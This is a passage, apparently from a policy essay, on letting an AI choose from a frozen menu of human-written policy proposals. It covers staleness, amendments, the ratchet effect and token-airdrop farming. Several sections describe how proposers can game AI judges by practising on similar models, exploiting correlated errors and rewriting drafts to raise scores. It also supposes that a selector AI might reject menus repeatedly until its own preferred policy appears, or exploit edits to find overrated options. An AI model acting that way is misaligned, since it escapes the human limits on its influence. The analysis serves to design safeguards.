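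A menu that stays closed resembles this last case. The proposers are in the position of the biased government, since they know how circumstances have affected their policies but would use any amendment to raise their scores. Under the model, a complete ban on amendments is justified only if the temptation to game is strong compared with the range of changes that might occur. Otherwise, proposers could be allowed limited amendments, such as raising their cost estimates by up to 10 per cent if no plausible rise in prices would justify more.

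The comparison is loose, because the biased party in the model makes the final choice and the limit applies to a single number, whereas here the selector makes the choice and a policy has many features. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* also corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", in which someone with the most urgent need may have to waste part of their money. The equivalent for a menu might be to deduct points from any proposal whose author amends it, so that only authors with a serious problem would make amendments.

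### How long a freeze stays worthwhile

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how staleness might compare with gaming. Suppose that the best policy changes steadily, so a frozen proposal falls behind it by d points a year. A fresh menu is fully up to date, but proposers know the rule, and their gaming always costs g points. After t years the frozen menu has lost dt points, so it is still the better one as long as

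t < g / d.

If d is 2 and g is 5, the frozen menu is better for 2.5 years. If proposals include instructions for foreseeable conditions, such as a rise in interest rates, and this reduces d to 0.5, the frozen menu is better for 10 years.

| Years since the menu closed | Frozen menu, fixed proposals | Frozen menu, conditional proposals | Fresh but gamed menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
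| 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

These periods apply to a single choice made t years after the menu closes. If the government has to decide at the start whether to use one menu continuously for T years, it should compare total losses. With fixed proposals, the frozen menu loses T² points and fresh menus lose 5T, so the frozen menu is better for up to five years.

The model also assumes that nobody games the frozen menu. If proposers guess at the rule and their guesses lower the menu's value by 2 points from the start, the frozen menu is better for only 1.5 years with fixed proposals and 6 years with conditional ones. But proposers may also get better at gaming a published rule, which would increase g and make the freeze worth keeping for longer.

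Steady change is perhaps the least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that circumstances usually stay the same, but each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a shock that lowers the value of the frozen proposals by 20 points. The average loss is still 2 points a year, but after 2.5 years there is a 77 per cent chance that no shock has occurred and the menu has lost no value. A government that discarded it on schedule would usually lose 5 points to gaming and gain nothing in return.

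### Europe's recovery plans

The European Union's national recovery plans are a real example of detailed policies that events overtook. In February 2021, the EU set up a fund to help member states recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. It amounted to €577 billion at the end of January 2026, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026). To get money, each government had to submit a plan of reforms and investments. The fund pays governments for progress towards agreed milestones and targets, not for the costs they incur, as The Brussels Times' *EU auditors disagree with Commission about absorption of recovery funding* explains. Governments knew these conditions when they wrote their plans, so the case offers evidence about how plans become outdated and are amended, but not about hiding the rule for choosing among proposals.

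The European Court of Auditors found in *The Commission's assessment of national recovery and resilience plans* (2022) that the European Commission had assessed the original plans appropriately overall, given the task's complexity and the lack of time, but warned that governments might struggle to carry them out. By then, Russia had invaded Ukraine and disrupted the energy supplies on which the plans depended. Russia had provided about a quarter of the EU's energy imports until 2022.

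Governments soon had to change their plans. Germany submitted its plan in April 2021 and got approval that July. The Council of the EU (2025) amended it four times, in February 2023, December 2023, July 2024 and July 2025, before Germany asked for another change in December 2025. The Council amended Czechia's plan in October 2023, November 2024 and July 2025. Portugal asked for a third set of changes in February 2025, after the Council of the EU (2025) had agreed to earlier ones in October 2023 and October 2024. The Council amended Romania's plan only once, in December 2023, before the Romanian government asked the Commission for more changes in September 2025.

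The first amendments to these four plans came 19 to 27 months after approval. This gives only a rough idea of how quickly such plans become outdated, because the period included a war and not every amendment was a response to new circumstances.

Many governments reopened their plans and added energy chapters to help the EU stop using Russian fuel. The European Court of Auditors' *REPowerEU plāna īstenošanai nepieciešams papildu impulss* (2026) concludes that these chapters were not the main driver of the EU's progress on energy, and gives them little of the credit for its large reduction in dependence on Russian fossil fuels. Extra investment was far below the €300 billion the EU had estimated it would need by 2030. The measures with clear numerical targets added little clean generating capacity, most of it solar, and governments often fell behind schedule. Reopening the plans let governments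 respond to changed circumstances but did not ensure that they responded well.

A larger wave of changes began in June 2025, when the European Commission (2025) published guidance on revising the plans before the fund closed. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the implementation of NextGenerationEU* urged governments to replace any measure they couldn't complete by 31 August 2026, to avoid losing their share of the money. According to the European Parliament (2026), all member states had been revising their plans by February 2026, greatly reducing the number of milestones and targets. Eunews (2026) reported that governments could make no more changes to the plans from 31 May.

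Apelblat (2026), in *The devil in the details*, reports that the auditors then found irregularities in the €45.4 billion the fund spent in 2025 and issued a qualified opinion, which means that the problems were not pervasive. Bonini (2026), in *Recovery Fund, Corte dei conti UE*, reports that they had checked amendments by eight countries, including Italy, and objected that governments had rewritten targets to obtain money they could not otherwise have justified.

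A government could thus amend its plan either to replace a project that the energy crisis had made pointless or to lower a target it was going to miss. Any government that reopens a menu of policies will have to tell these two reasons apart, and the proposers will know much more than it does about why they want a change.

### Proposals that say what to do if conditions change

Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could verify the new information, a contract could depend on it and would not have to trade commitment against flexibility. A housing proposal could likewise specify flats for sale while mortgage rates are below 5 per cent and flats for rent otherwise. It would not need amending when rates rose, so the change in rates would not give anyone a chance to tailor it to the AI's selection rule.

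But proposers can't foresee everything. The economists Halac and Yared, who extended the model to shocks that persist over time, note that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency. With three yes-or-no conditions, a proposer has to consider 8 combinations, and with ten, 1,024. A trade association can more easily pay someone to work through them than a tenants' group can.

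Proposers can also use conditions to hide unattractive terms. A builder might offer good, cheap homes in normal times but add a generous subsidy that starts if building costs rise by 1 per cent, which is almost certain. The selector should therefore score every version of a proposal and weight each score by how likely that version is to apply. If a scheme is worth 80 while mortgage rates stay low and 20 if they rise, and the chance of a rise is 30 per cent, its expected value is 62. Conditions should also depend on official statistics that no proposer can influence.

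### Expiry dates

A government could limit how stale a policy can be when the selector chooses it by setting a date after which the selector may no longer choose from the menu. In the model with steady change, the right date for fixed proposals would be 2.5 years after closing. But if the menu expires, the government must issue a new call to proposers who have already seen the rule.

Expiry dates give an advantage to anyone who controls those dates or the date of the selection. If proposals expire on different days, an official who dislikes the likely winner can delay the selection until that proposal expires. If proposers set their own dates, nearly all of them will pick the latest date allowed. A single expiry date for the whole menu and a selection date that officials fix before they read the proposals would prevent both problems.

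### Letting the selector choose none of the proposals

If every proposal has gone out of date, the selector needs a way to reject them all. It could do this under the earlier suggestion to keep the current policy unless another one reaches a minimum score, as long as it scores both the current policy and the alternatives on up-to-date facts.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a fixed fallback. It models someone who delegates a choice to a better-informed agent. This person knows the agent's bias, b, but has no idea how likely each situation is. The best rule always allows one default action and may also allow a range of others with randomly set limits. It excludes actions just above the default, in the direction of the agent's bias. If b is 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the rule forbids everything between that and 0.59. The worst-case regret, meaning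 the largest expected shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, is about 0.17, compared with 0.25 without such a rule.

For a menu, the nearest equivalent might be to let the selector replace the current policy only with one that is clearly better, since a small advantage could easily come from an error in the score or the selector's bias. However, the model concerns actions on a numerical scale, so it doesn't determine how much better the new policy should be.

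A fallback also gives people who benefit from the current policy a reason to lobby for a high minimum score, since one set high enough would block every alternative. If rejecting the menu leads to a new call for proposals, the losing proposers can try again knowing more about the selection rule. The AI would gain influence too if it could reject one menu after another, because it might keep doing so until somebody proposed the policy it would have chosen without a menu. That would undermine the purpose of restricting it to human proposals. The government could prevent this by allowing one rejection and then returning the decision to people.

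### Reopening the menu after a shock

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that reopens the menu if circumstances change enough. In the example with a 10 per cent yearly chance of a shock, a government with a perfect trigger would lose nothing until the first shock, and only the 5 points a year from gaming after that. The chance of at least one shock in ten years is about 65 per cent, so the expected loss in the tenth year would be about 3.3 points. With fresh menus, the government would lose 5 points every year.

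Real triggers are less reliable. A trigger based on building costs would miss a sudden rise in the number of homeless families. A vague one would catch more changes but invite more requests, as the recovery plans suggest. EU law allows a government to seek changes to its plan if it is no longer achievable because of "objective circumstances". Czechia used this clause in November 2025 to request amendments concerning 109 measures. Some or all of the amendments may have been necessary, but a clause that can cover 109 measures at once does little to limit what a government can request.

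A numerical trigger would be harder to interpret loosely. The government could reopen the list if an official index of building costs rises by more than 15 per cent, and let proposers change only the parts of their policies that depend on those costs. Large builders might still be able to set off some triggers on purpose. If the list reopened whenever the number of new homes fell below a certain level, they could force a reopening by delaying a few big projects.

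### Letting the AI update old proposals

The AI could also update the proposals itself. This would be quick, and proposers would get no chance to amend their policies after seeing the rule. But it would let the AI write part of the policy, and the menu was meant to stop it from enacting its own policies.

Letting an AI make even small edits to a proposal can give it many more policies to choose from. Suppose a housing proposal has ten features, such as the site, the rent and the size of the flats, and the AI may choose among three versions of each. One proposal then becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies. If the AI badly overrates one policy in 10,000, it would badly overrate about six of these on average, and an AI that searched for the highest score would probably find one.

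Proposers could also take advantage of this. A vague proposal to "build suitable homes wherever they are most needed" lets the AI fill in whatever details score best, so it might beat a scheme that another group had worked out in full. The government would have to reject proposals that leave the important decisions open.

Limiting updates to arithmetic would be safer. An office separate from the selector could multiply every cost estimate by the official change in prices, using formulas the government published with the call. This wouldn't help if the site of an estate had started to flood, because someone would have to choose a new site. The government could leave that choice to the original author, but an author who had seen the rule would have a reason to pick the site that scored best.

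## Keeping proposers uninformed after the first round

The government publishes the selection rule at the end of a freeze. If it uses the same rule in a second call for policies, every proposer can write a whole policy to fit it, and closing the list early no longer keeps the rule from them.

A government could instead accept the risks of opacity and keep the rule secret after the first selection as well. That might not work for long, because proposers can learn about a rule from what it selects.

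### What a winning policy reveals

In the earlier example, a proposer switches from an honest policy, H, to a tuned one, G, once they are more than about 66 per cent confident that the government uses rule A. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cheap policy wins with probability 0.8 under rule A and 0.3 under rule B. The proposer starts out thinking the rules equally likely, and then a cheap policy wins. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability of A becomes

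(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

Submitting G is now worth about 3.7 to the proposer and submitting H about 3.1, so one cheap winner is enough to make the tuned proposal the better choice again. A second cheap winner would raise the probability of A to 0.88.

Proposers who were more doubtful at the start take longer to change their minds. Someone who gave rule A less than a 42 per cent chance still submits H after one cheap policy wins, and someone who gave it less than 21 per cent still does so after two. The evidence can also mislead proposers, because a cheap policy has a 30 per cent chance of winning even if the government is using rule B. When one does win, proposers may give up policies they believe in for ones that rule B rarely selects.

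Telling proposers their scores reveals far more about the rule than telling them who won. The estate on the edge of the city scored 95 for cheapness and 40 for access to jobs. Suppose its developer loses and gets a letter giving these scores and a total of 78.5. If w is the weight on cheapness, then 95w + 40(1 − w) = 78.5, so w is 70 per cent and the weight on access to jobs is 30 per cent. If the rule is a weighted total of ten criteria, nine letters will usually be enough to work out all the weights, and a trade association can collect nine letters from its members. A statement of reasons can make the arithmetic unnecessary, for example by praising the winner's low cost per home.

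People already pool information in this way. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that asked the public to donate data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm. A rule that proposers learn only roughly may also lead to more mistakes than a published one, as a secret rule did in lending.

The chance that the rule has leaked grows with every round. If each round brings a 10 per cent chance that an official or contractor reveals the rule, the chance that it is still secret after five rounds is 59 per cent.

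### Practising on a similar AI

Proposers can test their drafts on an AI that resembles the selector to learn what the selector is likely to favor before it picks a winner. This works better the more closely AI judges agree.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. One AI's score therefore predicts another's much better than a human reviewer's score does, though it still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

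AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially true of accurate models and of models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two kinds of AI judge from different companies and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with human ratings.

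Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Among their ten judges, the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. So if a practice model badly overrates a housing policy, there is a fair chance that the selector will too, even if the government has kept its choice of model secret.

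There is less agreement about how much proposers can gain by rewriting. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 papers in response to AI reviews, without any new research, at a cost of about 25 cents each. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. They rose even when the rewriting and reviewing models came from different companies. The rewritten papers also became more like each other, so a menu might become more uniform if proposers all practised on the same few models.

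*Review Arcade* objects that the instructions in that experiment may have encouraged substantial changes. With similar instructions that left out the parts that might have done so, ten rounds of editing made no clear difference to the scores of 984 papers. When the instructions strictly limited the editing model to superficial changes, 36 per cent of scores rose and 22 per cent fell. For unedited papers, chance alone raised 27 per cent of scores and lowered 28 per cent. Light editing therefore helped modestly. The same model acted as editor and reviewer, so the result doesn't show whether practising on one model helps with another.

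The study also found that AI reviewers are inconsistent. When four models each reviewed the same papers three times with the same instructions, at least one of the three scores differed for about 40 per cent of papers. This makes it harder to learn from a single practice run, but a proposer can have a draft scored a hundred times and average the results.

Proposers gain a further advantage if they know which model will choose. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written CVs. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a CV, or adding votes from smaller models, reduced the bias by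 17 to 63 per cent. A government could use the same remedies and avoid naming its model, but proposers could still try each of the leading models.

Another possible defence is to have the AI work out its own answer before it compares the candidates. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this after finding that an automated optimiser learned to game a standard AI judge through how candidates were presented. The defence worked only as well as the judge understood the task, and it made outcomes worse on a task the judge couldn't solve. In housing policy, a selector that first drafted its ideal policy would also favour the proposals closest to that draft, although the menu is supposed to keep the AI's own policies out.

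Some developers also publish the principles they train their models on. In January 2026, Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, a long account of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. A version had already leaked in late 2025. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, a user called Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values, and Anthropic soon confirmed that it had used the document in training.

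If a government chose Claude as its selector, proposers could search this document for hints. They wouldn't find the weights for rents or parks, because the document describes a model's general character. The hints would be most useful if the government's own criteria were vague, for instance if it told Claude to pick the fairest policy without defining fairness.

### Holding back in the first round

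Proposers who expect a second round may not be honest even in the first. The reason is what economists call the ratchet effect, which gives people an incentive to hold back today when good results would lead to harder targets tomorrow. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied this in planned economies, where an enterprise has to weigh the reward for doing better now against the harder targets that will follow.

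*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is efficient and can't commit to how they will treat it later. In an example with invented numbers, making y units costs an inefficient factory y²/2 and an efficient one y²/4. The planner pays 10 per unit and charges a fixed fee of 50.

| | Units made | Revenue | Production cost | Fee | Profit |
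|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient factory | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Efficient factory, doing its best | 20 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Efficient factory, holding back | 10 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Holding back costs the efficient factory 25 in the first year. If it does its best, the planner learns that it is efficient and raises the next year's fee until the factory makes no profit. If it convinces the planner that it is inefficient, the factory gets the same terms again and makes 50. The planner can therefore rely on efficient factories to do their best only if they value next year's money at most half as much as this year's.

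A planner can make holding back more expensive by paying a higher rate per unit in the first period. If the planner pays 14 per unit and adjusts the fee so that an inefficient factory still breaks even, holding back costs 49 instead of 25. Nearly any factory that prefers money now to money later would then do its best. Freixas and colleagues proved that if higher pay always makes holding back more expensive, the best rate for the first period is at least as high as the best rate when there is only one period.

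They suggest that the effect is very general, and give the example of an efficient typist who soon has too much work. Something similar could happen with a menu of policies. Suppose a builder can put up flats for £150,000 each, but officials expect them to cost £200,000. If it proposes £150,000, officials may demand that price in every later call, so it might propose £190,000 instead. The freeze doesn't prevent this, because the builder doesn't need to know the selection rule to realise that officials will read its proposal.

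Taken strictly, this means that proposers are honest in the first round only if nobody foresees another. But in the model, people still do their best if holding back hurts them enough now or if they care little about later rounds. A tenants' group with damp flats has little to gain by saving its best idea for a call in three years' time, while a large builder that expects to answer every call has much more to gain from waiting.

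If the government plans to keep the rule secret, proposers also have a reason to use the first round as an experiment. A trade association could get ten members to submit different kinds of policy, including some that none of them wants, to see which score well. Publishing the rule after the first selection removes this motive, but only because everyone then knows what the association was trying to learn.

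### Digital-token giveaways

The closest real case of repeated selection under criteria announced late is the airdrop, a giveaway of tokens to past users of a project that runs on a blockchain (a shared digital record of transactions). Recipients can usually sell the tokens for money. In September 2020, the trading service Uniswap gave at least 400 tokens to each of about 221,000 addresses, which work like account numbers. The tokens rewarded past activity, and Uniswap announced the criteria afterwards, so few users could have set out to earn them.

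People then began to use new services in the hope of a giveaway. Such "farmers" had used the exchange dYdX to qualify for its 2021 token giveaway before it officially announced one. In March 2023, Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, gave tokens to about 583,000 addresses and counted only activity before 6 February. The cutoff excluded activity prompted by the announcement, but not earlier activity by people who had guessed that a giveaway was coming. Farmers could also automate their activity with software and use earlier giveaways to guess what the next project might reward.

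The projects could still keep their exact criteria secret, but they lost a greater advantage, which was that people didn't expect any selection at all. A government would lose this advantage after its first call, even if it built its first menu from old manifestos and reports. Think tanks that saw it enact a policy from an old report would start writing reports with the selector in mind.

Transaction records up to October 2024 show how many of the tokens from nine giveaways went to an exchange for sale in the recipient's first transfer.

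| Project | Addresses that received tokens | Share of tokens sold in the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 516 | 66% |
| 1inch | 43,806 | 59% |
| Optimism | 160,603 | 48% |
| ENS | 102,824 | 47% |
| Uniswap | 221,087 | 44% |
| Tornado Cash | 5,474 | 34% |
| Arbitrum | 583,137 | 29% |
| Arkham | 64,724 | 20% |
| dYdX | 72,870 | 14% |

These figures fit the idea that many recipients were farmers who wanted only the money, but they don't prove it. Genuine users may also prefer cash, and the records don't show why anyone sold. The order of the table also fits the farming explanation poorly. Farmers had prepared for dYdX's giveaway, yet it had the lowest share of quick sales. Uniswap's recipients had much less reason to expect anything, and they sold 44 per cent. The highest figure comes from a giveaway to only 516 addresses.

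Arbitrum's activity after the giveaway is just as hard to interpret. Transactions per address fell to less than three quarters of their earlier level, which could mean that farmers had left. But the number of active addresses stayed about 50 per cent higher than before the giveaway, and the value of the assets people kept on the network rose by more than 50 per cent and mostly stayed at that level. Some competing networks gained as many users over the same period without giving anything away, so the giveaway may not have caused the growth.

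LayerZero, a project that connects different blockchains, tried to use people's uncertainty to get them to report themselves. Unchained (2024) reported that the project had already recorded who qualified for tokens when it made an offer to people who had used several accounts to claim more. Those who reported themselves would get 15 per cent of their allocation, and those who didn't would face severe consequences. If getting caught means losing everything, people gain by confessing only when they think their chance of escaping is below 15 per cent. The offer therefore works best when people don't know how good LayerZero is at catching them.

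Critics replied that farmers had helped LayerZero test its system and improve its early figures, and that LayerZero might wrongly punish people who were just very active. A government could make a similar offer to groups that had flooded the menu with near-copies, letting them keep one entry if they admitted to the rest. It couldn't do the same for strategic proposals, since writing a policy to win doesn't break any rule.

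The problem is probably less severe for policy menus than for token giveaways in one respect. A giveaway rewards thousands of people at once, so a farmer who guesses roughly right still gets something. A call for policies may have a single winner, which makes a rough guess worth less. But the winner may get a housing programme worth millions, and a large builder can spend far more than most farmers on studying past rounds.

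### Ways to run more than one round

The simplest way to avoid an informed second round is to hold only one. A government could call for policies on housing, transport and energy together, close all three menus on the same day, and have the AI choose from each before anyone outside learns the results. This would also prevent the ratchet effect if proposers believed there would be no more calls, but they might not, since the next government could issue one. Small charities would have to write all their proposals at once. The government would also apply an untested rule to all three decisions, while separate rounds would let it fix any fault after the first. If it kept the menus for later decisions, the proposals would become outdated.

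A government could also invite new proposers each time. People who can enter only once have no reason to hold back for a later round, so this would counter the ratchet effect. But it would do little to keep the rule hidden, because new proposers can still read about earlier winners. It would also exclude the organisations that know most about housing, and builders could get around it by setting up new companies or hiring consultants who had worked on earlier proposals.

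Competition may reduce the ratchet effect without excluding anyone. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a labour-market experiment in which people held back substantially without competition and hardly at all with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Similarly, the builder that could put up flats for £150,000 would take a risk by proposing £190,000 if a rival might offer £170,000. But the experiment was about pay and output, and competition for a place on the menu would also give proposers more reason to study the rule.

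Delaying the results would slow proposers' learning, but a government can't hide the winning policy for long if it means to enact it. In the example with rules A and B, knowing the winner was enough to bring back the tuned proposal. A government could still withhold the scores, the reasons and the rule itself for several rounds, which would at least stop proposers from calculating the weights. But losing proposers would then wait years to find out whether officials had applied the rule properly, and the government might have built the homes by then.

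Random selection makes each winner less informative. Suppose the selector is a quantilizer, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of proposals, and this narrows the gap between the rules so that a cheap policy wins with probability 0.6 under A and 0.45 under B. One cheap winner then raises the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.57, and it takes three in a row to push it past 0.66. The drawback is that the government will often enact a policy that isn't the top scorer. Randomness also won't keep proposers uninformed if officials publish the scores.

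Changing the rule between rounds is the most direct remedy, because it makes old information less useful. Suppose the government publishes rule A after the first round, then chooses between A and another rule, B, by a lottery whose odds everyone knows. To keep the chance of A at or below 66 per cent, it has to give B a chance of at least 34 per cent. If the government expects policies selected under B to be worth 10 points less on average, the lottery lowers the average value of the selected policies by about 3.4 points a round. It is worth holding if it prevents more damage than that from gaming.

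Changing the selection rule between rounds works only if the rules differ enough to favour different proposals and each is still acceptable. A government that cares about cost, for example, can't ignore it every other year to keep the rule unpredictable. Proposers can also look for policies that do fairly well under every rule used so far. A new secret formula didn't stop people from manipulating Colombia's poverty index.

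Replacing the AI may change less than it seems to. If leading models share many of their errors, a policy that exploited the errors of last year's model may also score too highly with this year's, even if another company made it. A government that wants the replacement to make a difference would have to test both models on the same past proposals and check that they overrate different ones.

New rules can also bring back the ratchet effect. If officials read the first round's proposals and then raise the minimum standard, proposers who expect this will hold back in the first round. The government could avoid this by writing the rules for five rounds before the first call and publishing a fingerprint of each, so that nothing a proposer revealed could affect a later rule. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never does worse by committing in advance, because it can commit to what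 it would have done anyway.

They also explain that planners rarely do this because long plans take a lot of work to design, new information arrives that the plan should have taken into account, and a successor may not feel bound by it. A newly elected government could throw out the remaining sealed rules. If it kept them, it might have to choose housing policies using weights that residents had stopped agreeing with years earlier.
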